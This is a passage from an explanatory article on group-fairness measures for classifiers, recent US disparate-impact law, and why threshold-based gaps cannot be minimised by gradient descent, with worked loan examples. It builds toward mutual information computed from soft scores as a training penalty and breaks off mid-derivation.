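# Mutual information as a training objective for group fairness, and why group-disparity measures are hard to optimise directly

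## What are group-disparity measures, and how is a classifier trained?

Group-disparity measures are statistics that compare how a decision procedure treats different demographic groups, such as men and women or people of different races. The simplest is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Machine-learning researchers use these measures to judge classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, and they call this work group fairness.

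Statisticians and test designers argued over how to define a fair selection test in the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Many computer scientists took up the question after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's maker disputed the finding, and the two sides disagreed largely about which measure of fairness to apply.

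A group disparity is easy to compute from a list of decisions. Training a classifier to have a small disparity is harder, because the standard training procedure cannot minimise the disparity directly. Researchers therefore train on surrogates, which are quantities that the procedure can minimise instead. One surrogate is mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group.

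### Scores, decisions and eight applicants

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model takes facts about an applicant, such as income and existing debts, and outputs a score between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends to everyone whose score reaches a set threshold. The score is soft because it can take any value in its range, while the resulting yes or no is a hard decision. An employer does the same when it ranks job applications by software and interviews those above a cut-off.

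The sensitive attribute is the feature, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. It need not be one of the model's inputs. A model that isn't given race can still produce very different scores for different races, because other inputs, such as postcode, often carry much of the same information.

Here are eight applicants in two groups. The last column gives the true outcome, which a bank would learn only later and only for the people it lent to.

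| Group | Score | Decision at threshold 0.5 | Repays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | no | no |
| A | 0.6 | yes | no |
| A | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.2 | no | no |
| B | 0.4 | no | no |
| B | 0.45 | no | yes |
| B | 0.7 | yes | yes |

The bank accepts three of the four applicants in group A and one of the four in group B. The acceptance rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the gap between them is 0.5.

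### Three criteria and the largest gap

$G$ denotes the sensitive attribute, $Y$ the true outcome (1 for an applicant who repays, 0 for one who does not) and $\hat{Y}$ the hard decision (1 for yes). Most work on group fairness starts from one of three criteria.

**Demographic parity** requires the same acceptance rate in every group. For any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

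Some authors call it statistical parity, and others call it independence, since it holds exactly when the decision is statistically independent of the group.

**Equal opportunity** makes the same comparison among the truly positive cases only, here the people who would repay:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b).$$

**Equalised odds**, also known as separation, adds a matching condition for the truly negative cases, so that people who would not repay also have the same chance of a loan whatever their group:

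$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

A real classifier almost never meets any of these exactly, so auditors measure how far it falls short. With two groups they take the difference between the two group rates, where a group rate is the share of a group that receives the outcome in question. With many groups they usually take the largest gap, the maximum difference over all pairs. If $r_g$ is the rate of group $g$,

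$$\Delta = \max_{a,b} |r_a - r_b| = \max_g r_g - \min_g r_g .$$

The largest gap between groups depends only on the rates for the best-treated and worst-treated groups. For demographic parity, these are overall acceptance rates, and for equal opportunity, they are acceptance rates among the truly positive. For equalised odds, an auditor calculates the largest gap among the truly positive and the largest gap among the truly negative, and commonly reports the larger of the two.

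All of these numbers depend on both the model and the threshold. In the table below, the eight scores stay the same and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold | Acceptance rates, A and B | Gap | Gap among those who repay | Gap among those who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.42 | 3/4 and 2/4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 | 3/4 and 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.42 the classifier satisfies equal opportunity but fails the other two criteria. At 0.35 it satisfies all three, which is possible here because half of each group repays. When repayment rates differ between groups, the criteria generally conflict.

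The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of criterion. Suppose a bank accepts 75% of white men, 25% of white women, 25% of Black men and 75% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. The acceptance rate is then 50% for each sex and each race, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately finds no gap. But acceptance rates differ by up to 50 percentage points between intersectional subgroups, which are defined by several sensitive attributes at once. Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, argue that most methods for making classifiers fairer miss such gaps because they treat each sensitive attribute separately. The number of subgroups also grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 subgroups and 780 pairs to compare.

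### Why auditors use gaps and ratios, and where US law stands

An auditor can compute an acceptance gap from the decision on each applicant and the applicant's group, without access to the model's internals. A judge or a manager can understand the result without technical training. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, the auditor must also know the true outcomes, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

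The best-known cut-off is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For the eight applicants, the ratio is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or one third, which is far below 0.8. Another rule of thumb accepts a difference in selection rates between −0.2 and +0.2. The applicants' difference of 0.5 is outside that range too.

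The ratio is the stricter test. Because no rate can exceed 1, a difference of more than 0.2 always means a ratio below 0.8, but a ratio below 0.8 can occur with a much smaller difference. If an employer hires 10% of one group and 5% of another, the difference is 0.05, well within the 0.2 band, but the ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. When outcomes are rare, the choice of measure can therefore determine whether an audit flags a disparity.

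US lawyers use the term disparate impact for a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised employers' liability for it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such claims low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

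The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further on June 9, 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that liability for disparate effects alone pushes employers to decide by race. The Office kept disparate-impact liability under Title VII, but in a much narrower form. Under its reading, a plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it. The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

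Other parts of the government have moved the same way. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026), and the health department issued a final rule on disparate impact in October (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the most important regulator for lending, and civil rights advocates are challenging its rollback of lending-discrimination protections in court (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

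Even so, group gaps still carry some legal weight. The Justice Department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Record-keeping under the Uniform Guidelines received a routine renewal in June that runs to June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, but the commission had not yet issued one when the National Law Review reported on the agenda. The four-fifths rule therefore appears not to have been rescinded, though the Justice Department considers the Guidelines that contain it unlawful.

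In its June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The opinion does not discuss machine learning, but by its reasoning, an employer who trains a model to narrow a racial gap could face a discrimination claim.

### How training works

Training a classifier means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers that it uses to turn inputs into a score. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models, the parameters are a weight for each input and a constant $b$. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and $b$, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

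Training needs a loss, a single number that is large when the predictions are bad. The usual choice for yes-or-no problems is cross-entropy. An applicant with score $s$ contributes $-\ln s$ if they repay and $-\ln(1-s)$ if they do not, and the loss is the average of these contributions. For example, the member of group A who scores 0.9 and repays contributes 0.11, and the member of group B who scores 0.45 and repays contributes 0.80. The average over all eight applicants is 0.44.

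The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent is the procedure of moving every parameter a small step against its slope and then repeating. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

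For cross-entropy in logistic regression, the slope with respect to $b$ is the score minus the outcome. For the group B applicant at 0.45 who repays, that is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. With a step size of 0.1, a step on this one case raises $b$ by 0.055, which raises the score to about 0.464 and lowers the applicant's loss from 0.80 to 0.77. But all applicants share the same $b$, so a step on the full data uses the average slope. The eight scores average 0.544 and half the applicants repay, so the average slope is +0.044 and the step lowers $b$ slightly.

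With millions of records, computing the gradient on all of them at every step would be slow. Practitioners instead draw a minibatch, a small random sample of perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred records, take a step using its gradient, and then draw another. The steps are noisy, but on average they follow the gradient for the full dataset. This sampling is awkward for fairness because minibatches often miss small groups entirely. If a group makes up 1% of the data, more than half of all minibatches of 64 contain none of its members.

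### Where fairness enters

Mondal and colleagues group fairness methods by whether they intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by reweighting examples or altering labels so that the sensitive attribute predicts the outcome less well. In-processing, which includes mutual-information training, changes the training objective. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs, typically through the thresholds, without changing the model itself. According to Mondal and colleagues, pre-processed data may not suit the model later trained on it, and post-processing cannot repair a bias deep in the features a model has learned.

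An in-processing method can bring in a fairness quantity $F(\theta)$ as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint sets a ceiling $\varepsilon$, and training looks for the lowest loss among the models that stay under it:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\theta) \le \varepsilon .$$

A penalty adds the quantity to the loss, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$ that sets how much unfairness counts against prediction error:

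$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda F(\theta).$$

Suppose that only two models are available, one with a loss of 0.40 and an $F$ of 0.10, and the other with a loss of 0.45 and an $F$ of 0.02. If $F$ has a ceiling of 0.05, only the second model is admissible. If $\lambda F$ is instead added to the loss as a penalty, the choice depends on the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are 0.45 and 0.46, so the first model is preferred, while at $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.50 and 0.47, so the second is. The preference switches at $\lambda = 0.625$, which can't be worked out without knowing the loss and $F$ of both models.

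Penalties are still popular because gradient descent works as before, with one more term to differentiate. However, a developer who needs a gap below 0.05 cannot set that limit directly. Instead, developers usually train the model repeatedly with different penalty weights and choose from the results.

The effect of the weight also depends on the scales of the two terms. If the fairness term is typically a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss, a weight of 1 will have almost no effect. Mondal and colleagues therefore divide each term's gradient by the largest value of that term on the training data. Their method also searches for the Pareto front instead of using one fixed weight. The Pareto front is the set of models for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and the developer chooses among them.

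## Why can gradient descent not minimise the largest gap between groups directly?

The largest gap between groups has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient usually gives no direction for reducing it. Papers on fairness often describe the gap only as non-differentiable, a term that covers both jumps, which come from the threshold, and kinks, which come from the absolute value and the maximum. Jumps harm training far more than kinks do. The gap is also non-convex, so it can have many local minima, and finding the lowest one can take an impractical amount of computation.

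### The threshold makes group rates jump

In the bank example, where the gap is 0.5, the applicant closest to the threshold is the member of group B who scores 0.45. If training raises that score by 0.04, to 0.49, the bank still refuses the loan and the gap stays at 0.5. If training raises it by 0.06, to 0.51, the bank grants the loan. Group B's acceptance rate then rises from 1/4 to 2/4, and the gap jumps from 0.5 to 0.25 without taking any value in between.

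Training rarely changes only one score. In logistic regression, for example, raising the constant $b$ raises all eight scores. The table below gives the gap for every possible change in $b$, with the other weights and the threshold of 0.5 held fixed.

| Change in $b$ | Acceptance rates, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| below −2.20 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| −2.20 to −1.39 | 1/4 and 0 | 0.25 |
| −1.39 to −0.85 | 2/4 and 0 | 0.5 |
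| −0.85 to −0.41 | 2/4 and 1/4 | 0.25 |
| −0.41 to 0.20 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 to 0.41 | 3/4 and 2/4 | 0.25 |
| 0.41 to 0.85 | 3/4 and 3/4 | 0 |
| 0.85 to 1.39 | 4/4 and 3/4 | 0.25 |
| above 1.39 | 4/4 and 4/4 | 0 |

Within each row the gap is constant, so its slope is zero. At the boundaries between rows the gap jumps and has no slope. The model starts at a change of 0, and the nearest jump is 0.20 away, so the slope at the starting point does not indicate that raising $b$ by 0.5 would close the gap.

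The same holds for any model. Let $s_i(\theta)$ be the score of person $i$, $\tau$ the threshold and $n_g$ the number of people in group $g$. The group's acceptance rate is

$$r_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[s_i(\theta) \ge \tau],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A small change in $\theta$ leaves every indicator as it was unless someone's score lies exactly on the threshold. The gradient of $r_g$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of the gap $\Delta$. Adding the gap to the loss as a penalty gives

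$$\nabla (L + \lambda \Delta) = \nabla L + \lambda \cdot 0 = \nabla L .$$

In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, comparing a score with a threshold produces a value that has no gradient. A penalty computed from these values has no effect on training, so a developer who sets its weight $\lambda$ to 1,000 gets the same model as one who leaves the penalty out. The mistake is easy to miss because training runs without an error message.

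More data makes the steps smaller, but each step is still flat. With 100,000 people in each group, one changed decision moves a rate by only 0.00001, so a graph of the rate against $b$ looks like a smooth curve even though its slope is zero between the jumps. A developer could estimate the overall trend by changing $b$ by a finite amount and recounting the decisions. For the eight applicants, raising $b$ by 0.3 lowers the gap from 0.5 to 0.25, an average slope of about −0.83. But this takes an extra pass over the data for each parameter, and a neural network can have millions of parameters.

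The steps can also prevent the gap from being exactly zero. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of one group with two relevant members and another with three. The smaller group's rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the larger group's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1.

Accuracy has the same problem, since the share of wrong decisions is also an average of indicators. Developers avoid this by training on cross-entropy. At a threshold of 0.5, every wrong decision has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so a low average loss guarantees a low error rate. It does not guarantee a small gap between groups, because a model can make few errors overall and still accept groups at very different rates.

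### The absolute value and the maximum add kinks

To see the effect of the maximum alone, suppose that the group rates did change smoothly with the parameters. Three groups have rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the largest gap is 0.4. Its slopes with respect to the three rates are

$$\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial r_1}, \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial r_2}, \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial r_3}\right) = (1, 0, -1).$$

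A step against this gradient lowers the highest rate and raises the lowest, but does not push the middle one either way. If the first group's rate falls below 0.5 while the third group's is still the lowest, the second group's rate becomes the highest and the slopes switch to (0, 1, −1). The gap has a kink at this switch, a point where the slope differs on the two sides, as the absolute value does at zero.

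Gradient descent can cope with kinks. At a kink it uses a subgradient, which for a function of one variable is any number between the slopes on the two sides. Many neural networks already contain kinks, because their units compute the maximum of zero and some input. Mondal and colleagues replace the threshold's step with a function that has two kinks but no jumps, and train on that. But indicators have jumps, and *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes them as "not even semi-differentiable", meaning that at a jump at least one of the one-sided slopes does not exist.

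Kinks require some care with the step size. Suppose each step lowers the highest of the three rates by 0.15 and raises the lowest by 0.15. The rates go from 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, and the gap shrinks to 0.1. The next step overshoots to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which widens the gap to 0.2. The rates then return to 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, and the gap alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 indefinitely. The usual remedy is to shrink the steps as training proceeds.

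It is also possible to remove the maximum altogether. Cotter and colleagues describe a standard trick that introduces an extra variable, known as a slack variable, to stand for the maximum. Applied to the largest gap, the trick needs an upper limit $u$ and a lower limit $l$:

$$\min_{\theta, u, l} \; u - l \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \le r_g(\theta) \le u \;\text{ for every group } g .$$

With 40 subgroups, that makes 80 conditions instead of 780 pairs. The largest gap can be found without comparing pairs, so it largely avoids the objection that Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) raise in *MIFair*, that pairwise fairness measures scale poorly as the number of groups grows.

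Ignoring the groups in the middle causes other problems. Training may leave a group at 0.5 where it is even if the model could treat it better, and the highest and lowest rates in a small sample are often extreme partly by chance. Lowering the top rate also reduces the gap as much as raising the bottom one. *M2FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) gives an example with four groups' error rates, in which a new classifier makes more errors on the best-served group and the same number on the other three, so the gap shrinks although nobody is better off. This is an objection to the gap as a goal, however, and would apply even if the gap were easy to minimise.

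### Limits on group rates are non-convex and can be computationally hard

A function is convex if its value midway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Convex functions suit gradient descent because every local minimum is also a global minimum. The gap for the eight applicants is not convex, even with $b$ as the only parameter. Raising $b$ by 0.5 or by 1.5 gives a gap of 0, but raising it by 1.0, the midpoint, gives 0.25. A limit on the gap can therefore allow several separate ranges of $b$ and rule out the values between them.

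*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) says the indicator makes the problem both non-convex and non-differentiable. Cotter and colleagues say the indicators make the constraints non-differentiable, but that neural networks make the loss and the constraints non-convex even without them. They also show that Lagrange multipliers, a common method for handling constraints, may never converge to a solution when the problem is non-convex.

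Gradient descent trains neural networks well in practice even though their losses are non-convex, so non-convexity alone doesn't rule it out. But researchers have also proved that some versions of the optimisation problem with fairness constraints are computationally hard.

Woodworth and colleagues proved such a result for equalised odds with two groups. Their benchmark is the linear model with the lowest hinge loss, a convex alternative to cross-entropy, among those whose decisions satisfy equalised odds exactly. The task is to find a model whose loss exceeds the benchmark's by less than 1/8 and whose gaps between the groups are below 1/8 among both the truly positive and the truly negative. The model may be nonlinear and make random decisions, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in every case. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power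 of the problem's size.

The proof assumes that refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard, which roughly means that no efficient procedure can certify that a large random system of parity equations has no approximate solution. Woodworth and colleagues construct a population in which classifying one group well is already known to be hard under this assumption. The other group contains only two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a model can equalise the error rates only by classifying the first group well. Without the fairness condition, finding the linear model with the lowest hinge loss is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

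Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, studied a problem that arises in disparate-impact cases, which is to find a classifier that is at least as useful to a firm as its current one and has a smaller difference in selection rates between two groups. They assumed that the firm knows the whole population exactly and can accept or refuse each type of applicant separately. Even then, the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

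Laufer and colleagues' proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of integers add up to zero. For example, some of 7, 5, 3 and −10 do, since 7 + 3 − 10 = 0. They turn each positive integer into a type of applicant from one group and each negative integer into a type from the other, with the number of people of each type proportional to the integer's size. Accepting a type shifts the difference in selection rates by an amount proportional to its integer, so the difference is zero exactly when the accepted integers add up to zero. With 50 types, there are more than $10^{15}$ combinations to consider.

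Both are worst-case results, so real datasets may be much easier. Laufer and colleagues also show that a firm with full information can, in polynomial time, get as close as it likes to the smallest possible difference. They caution that this does not show how to train such a model from a sample. Approximation helps less with Woodworth and colleagues' problem, which is hard even when gaps of almost 1/8 are allowed.

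### Mutual information on hard decisions has the same zero gradient

The threshold is the main obstacle because its zero gradient means the fairness term has no effect on training. The other obstacles are less serious, since kinks are manageable, non-convexity is routine in neural networks, and the hardness results concern worst cases. In linear models, removing the threshold can also restore convexity. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, penalise differences between groups' mean scores before any threshold is applied. For models whose scores are linear in the parameters, this penalty is a convex quadratic function with a gradient everywhere. However, equal mean scores do not imply equal acceptance rates, so lowering the penalty may not narrow the gap in decisions.

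Other researchers keep the gap but smooth the threshold. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace the jump with a steep, smooth curve. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) replaces the indicators with a smooth, increasing function.

The same obstacle remains if mutual information replaces the gap. *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation* (Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues, 2026) derives this result. For an applicant with given inputs, the threshold produces one decision with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. These probabilities stay constant as the parameters change, until the applicant's score crosses the threshold. Their gradient is therefore zero, or undefined if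 the score is exactly at the threshold. Mutual information between the decision and the sensitive attribute depends on the parameters only through these probabilities, so its gradient is also zero or undefined.

For the eight applicants, the mutual information between group and hard decision is 0.131 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It stays at 0.131 if group B's score of 0.45 rises to 0.49, but drops to 0.034 if that score rises to 0.51, jumping at the same point as the gap.

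Developers can train a model on mutual information only if they compute it from soft scores, as Monnier and colleagues do with the model's output probabilities. They can also compute the largest gap between groups from soft scores, so any reason to prefer mutual information must be something other than differentiability, such as the way it combines many groups into one number.

### Searching without gradients

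Developers can also keep the hard decisions and use a gradient-free search, which tries many models, measures the quantity of interest on each and keeps the best. Jumps in that quantity do not matter because the search does not use slopes. If only the threshold can be adjusted, the search is easy, since eight different scores allow only nine different sets of decisions.

Laufer and colleagues trained 100 models on random resamples of the same data, measured the difference in selection rates between groups on separate data, and kept the model with the smallest difference. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, this reduced the difference on unseen data by 0.045 for decision trees and 0.017 for logistic regression, compared with the average of the 100 models. Their measure of usefulness fell by 0.019 for logistic regression. For random forests,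 which combine many decision trees, the difference fell by only 0.010, but usefulness rose by 0.012. On a smaller dataset of German credit applicants, where the difference was already tiny, they found no significant reduction. The method takes little compute, but it can only choose among models that ordinary training produces.

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate models that have different parameters, and scores each one. It then creates the next generation by combining the parameters of the better candidates and adding small random changes. Incremona and colleagues compared the running time of a genetic algorithm with that of their own gradient-based method, using a small neural network and synthetic data.

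| Records | Gradient-based training | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12 min | 34 min |
| 50,000 | 47 min | 14 h 49 min |
| 500,000 | 11 h 49 min | 18 days 14 h |

The genetic algorithm took almost three times as long as the gradient-based method on 5,000 records and about 38 times as long on 500,000. Incremona and colleagues estimate that the genetic algorithm would need more than 38 days for a million records, which their gradient-based method handled in under 19 hours. In their fits, running time grew roughly as the number of records to the power 1.35 for the genetic algorithm and 0.89 for the gradient-based method.

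These times do not measure how long each method needs to reach the same result, because the genetic algorithm optimises mutual information computed from hard decisions, while the gradient-based method optimises a smoothed version. The genetic algorithm also ran a fixed 200 candidates for 150 generations, or 30,000 passes over the data, while gradient-based training could stop once it no longer improved.

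The steep growth may be partly due to the implementation. With a fixed number of passes, the genetic algorithm's work should grow only in proportion to the data, but at these settings it processed roughly 74,000 records a second in the smallest test and 9,300 in the test with 500,000 records. Incremona and colleagues, who ran everything on a laptop, note that sequential steps in the genetic algorithm limit parallel processing. A better implementation might narrow the difference, but 30,000 passes over a large dataset would still take a lot of computation. Using the search to minimise the largest gap would take about as much, since most of the computation is spent running each candidate model on the data.

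## How does mutual information turn a fairness criterion into a training penalty?

Mutual information between a classifier's decision and the sensitive attribute is zero exactly when every group has the same acceptance rate. A penalty on mutual information therefore pushes a classifier towards demographic parity. If the penalty uses soft scores instead of hard decisions, gradient descent can reduce it. Researchers have trained classifiers this way since at least 2012. Their methods share one formula and differ mostly in how they estimate the rates in it.

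### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. The entropy of a decision $\hat{Y}$ is

$$H(\hat{Y}) = -\sum_{y} P(\hat{Y}=y) \ln P(\hat{Y}=y).$$

If a bank accepts a share $r$ of its applicants, the entropy of its decisions is $h(r) = -r \ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. The entropy is 0 when everyone gets the same decision and peaks at $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats, when the bank accepts half.

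The conditional entropy $H(\hat{Y} \mid G)$ is the average entropy within the groups, weighted by their sizes. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning the group:

$$I(\hat{Y};G) = H(\hat{Y}) - H(\hat{Y} \mid G).$$

The bank in the running example accepts four of its eight applicants, so the entropy of its decisions is 0.693 nats. It accepts three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B, so the entropy within each group is $h(0.75) = h(0.25) = 0.562$ nats. The mutual information between decision and group is the difference, 0.131 nats.

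An equivalent formula compares how often each combination of group and decision occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent:

$$I(\hat{Y};G) = \sum_{g}\sum_{y} P(g,y) \ln \frac{P(g,y)}{P(g)\,P(y)}.$$

Accepted members of group A make up 3/8 of the applicants. Under independence they would make up 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, so their term is 3/8 × ln 1.5, or 0.152. Rejected members of group A are rarer than they would be under independence, and their term is −0.087. Group B contributes the same two numbers, so the total is again 0.131.

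The formula is symmetric, so mutual information also measures how much a decision reveals about the group. Suppose someone who sees only the bank's decisions has to estimate the probability that each applicant is from group A. Without the decisions, their best estimate would be 1/2, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.693. With the decisions, they can estimate 3/4 for an accepted applicant, and the average loss falls to 0.562. In *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020) interpret mutual information this way for privacy, as an adversary's average gain. They chose it mainly because it is tractable and links privacy to fairness.

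### Zero mutual information is demographic parity

The proof uses the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Taking $x = P(g)P(y)/P(g,y)$ and summing over the combinations that occur gives

$$-I(\hat{Y};G) = \sum P(g,y) \ln \frac{P(g)P(y)}{P(g,y)} \le \sum \big[P(g)P(y) - P(g,y)\big] \le 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Mutual information is therefore never negative. If it is zero, both inequalities must be equalities, which requires $P(g,y) = P(g)P(y)$ for every combination of $g$ and $y$. Dividing by $P(g)$ gives $P(y \mid g) = P(y)$, so every group has the same acceptance rate. Conversely, if all groups have the same rate, every ratio in the formula is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so mutual information is zero.

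Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *INFOFAIR*, prefer mutual information to correlation because correlation detects only linear dependence. This limitation doesn't matter with two groups and a yes-or-no decision, where zero correlation implies independence, but with more groups correlation can miss a disparity. For example, if three equally large groups are coded 1, 2 and 3 and have acceptance rates of 50%, 80% and 50%, the correlation between code and decision is zero even though the second group's rate is 30 percentage points higher than the others'.

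To handle several sensitive attributes, Kang and colleagues combine them into a single variable with one value for each intersectional subgroup. They show that a classifier with demographic parity across these subgroups also has it for each attribute alone and for any smaller combination. This follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(\hat{Y};\text{sex},\text{race}) = I(\hat{Y};\text{sex}) + I(\hat{Y};\text{race} \mid \text{sex}).$$

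Neither term on the right can be negative, so the joint value is at least as large as the value for sex alone. But the joint value can be positive even when the values for sex and race are each 0. The bank in the earlier example accepts 75% of white men and Black women but 25% of white women and Black men, with all four subgroups the same size. The mutual information is 0 for sex and 0 for race, but 0.131 nats for the two together.

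Incremona and colleagues mention another option, a weighted sum with a separate term for each attribute. They suggest that this sum equals the joint value if the attributes are independent. The bank is a counterexample, because sex and race are independent among its applicants, but the sum is 0 and the joint value is not. A developer who wants to protect intersectional subgroups needs the joint version.

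### Other criteria need only a different benefit variable

Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates among the truly positive cases, so its counterpart is the mutual information within those cases, $I(\hat{Y};G \mid Y=1)$. The proof above applies unchanged to this smaller population. Equalised odds adds the truly negative cases, and the usual conditional mutual information averages the two:

$$I(\hat{Y};G \mid Y) = P(Y=1)\, I(\hat{Y};G \mid Y=1) + P(Y=0)\, I(\hat{Y};G \mid Y=0).$$

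Since neither part can be negative, the average is zero only if both parts are.

Monnier and colleagues generalise this pattern into a template called MIFair. A developer chooses a benefit variable $B$, computed from the prediction and the true label, that represents what the groups should receive equally. The measure of unfairness is then $I(G;B)$, where $G$ can combine any number of sensitive attributes. The table shows the five criteria they cover, with values for the eight applicants at a threshold of 0.5. Predictive equality means that acceptance rates among people whose true label is negative are the same in every group, and overall accuracy equality means the classifier is right equally often in every group.

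| Criterion | Benefit variable | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the decision | 0.131 |
| Equal opportunity | the decision, among those who repay | 0.216 |
| Predictive equality | the decision, among those who do not repay | 0.216 |
| Equalised odds | the decision, averaged over both outcomes | 0.216 |
| Overall accuracy equality | whether the decision matches the outcome | 0 |

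The bank meets overall accuracy equality exactly, because it is right about three of the four applicants in each group. But its one mistake in group A is lending to someone who will not repay, and its one mistake in group B is refusing someone who would.

For equalised odds, MIFair lets the developer choose the weights of the two outcomes instead of weighting them by frequency. The penalty is zero in the same cases for any positive weights, but the weights change which remaining disparities training reduces first.

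The template also covers predictions with more than two classes. If a model sorts people into three classes, zero mutual information means all groups have the same distribution over the three. A developer who cares about only one class can use membership of that class as the benefit.

Mutual information values for different criteria are hard to compare, because mutual information depends on the groups' rates as well as the difference between them. In the bank example, the gap between groups is 0.5 for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The mutual information is 0.131 for demographic parity, where the rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.216 for equal opportunity, where the rates are 1 and 0.5.

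On the Adult income data, Monnier and colleagues found values of 0.0037 for demographic parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for overall accuracy equality before applying any penalty. They concluded that the model was less biased in accuracy than in acceptance, but cautioned that raw values for different criteria are not on the same scale. To compare them, they suggested dividing by the entropy of the benefit variable.

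### Building the penalty from soft scores

Mutual information on hard decisions has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the penalty replaces each decision with the score behind it. If $s_i$ is the score of person $i$, $n_g$ the size of group $g$ and $n$ the total number of people, the soft rates are

$$r_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} s_i, \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i .$$

Inserting them into the formula for mutual information gives

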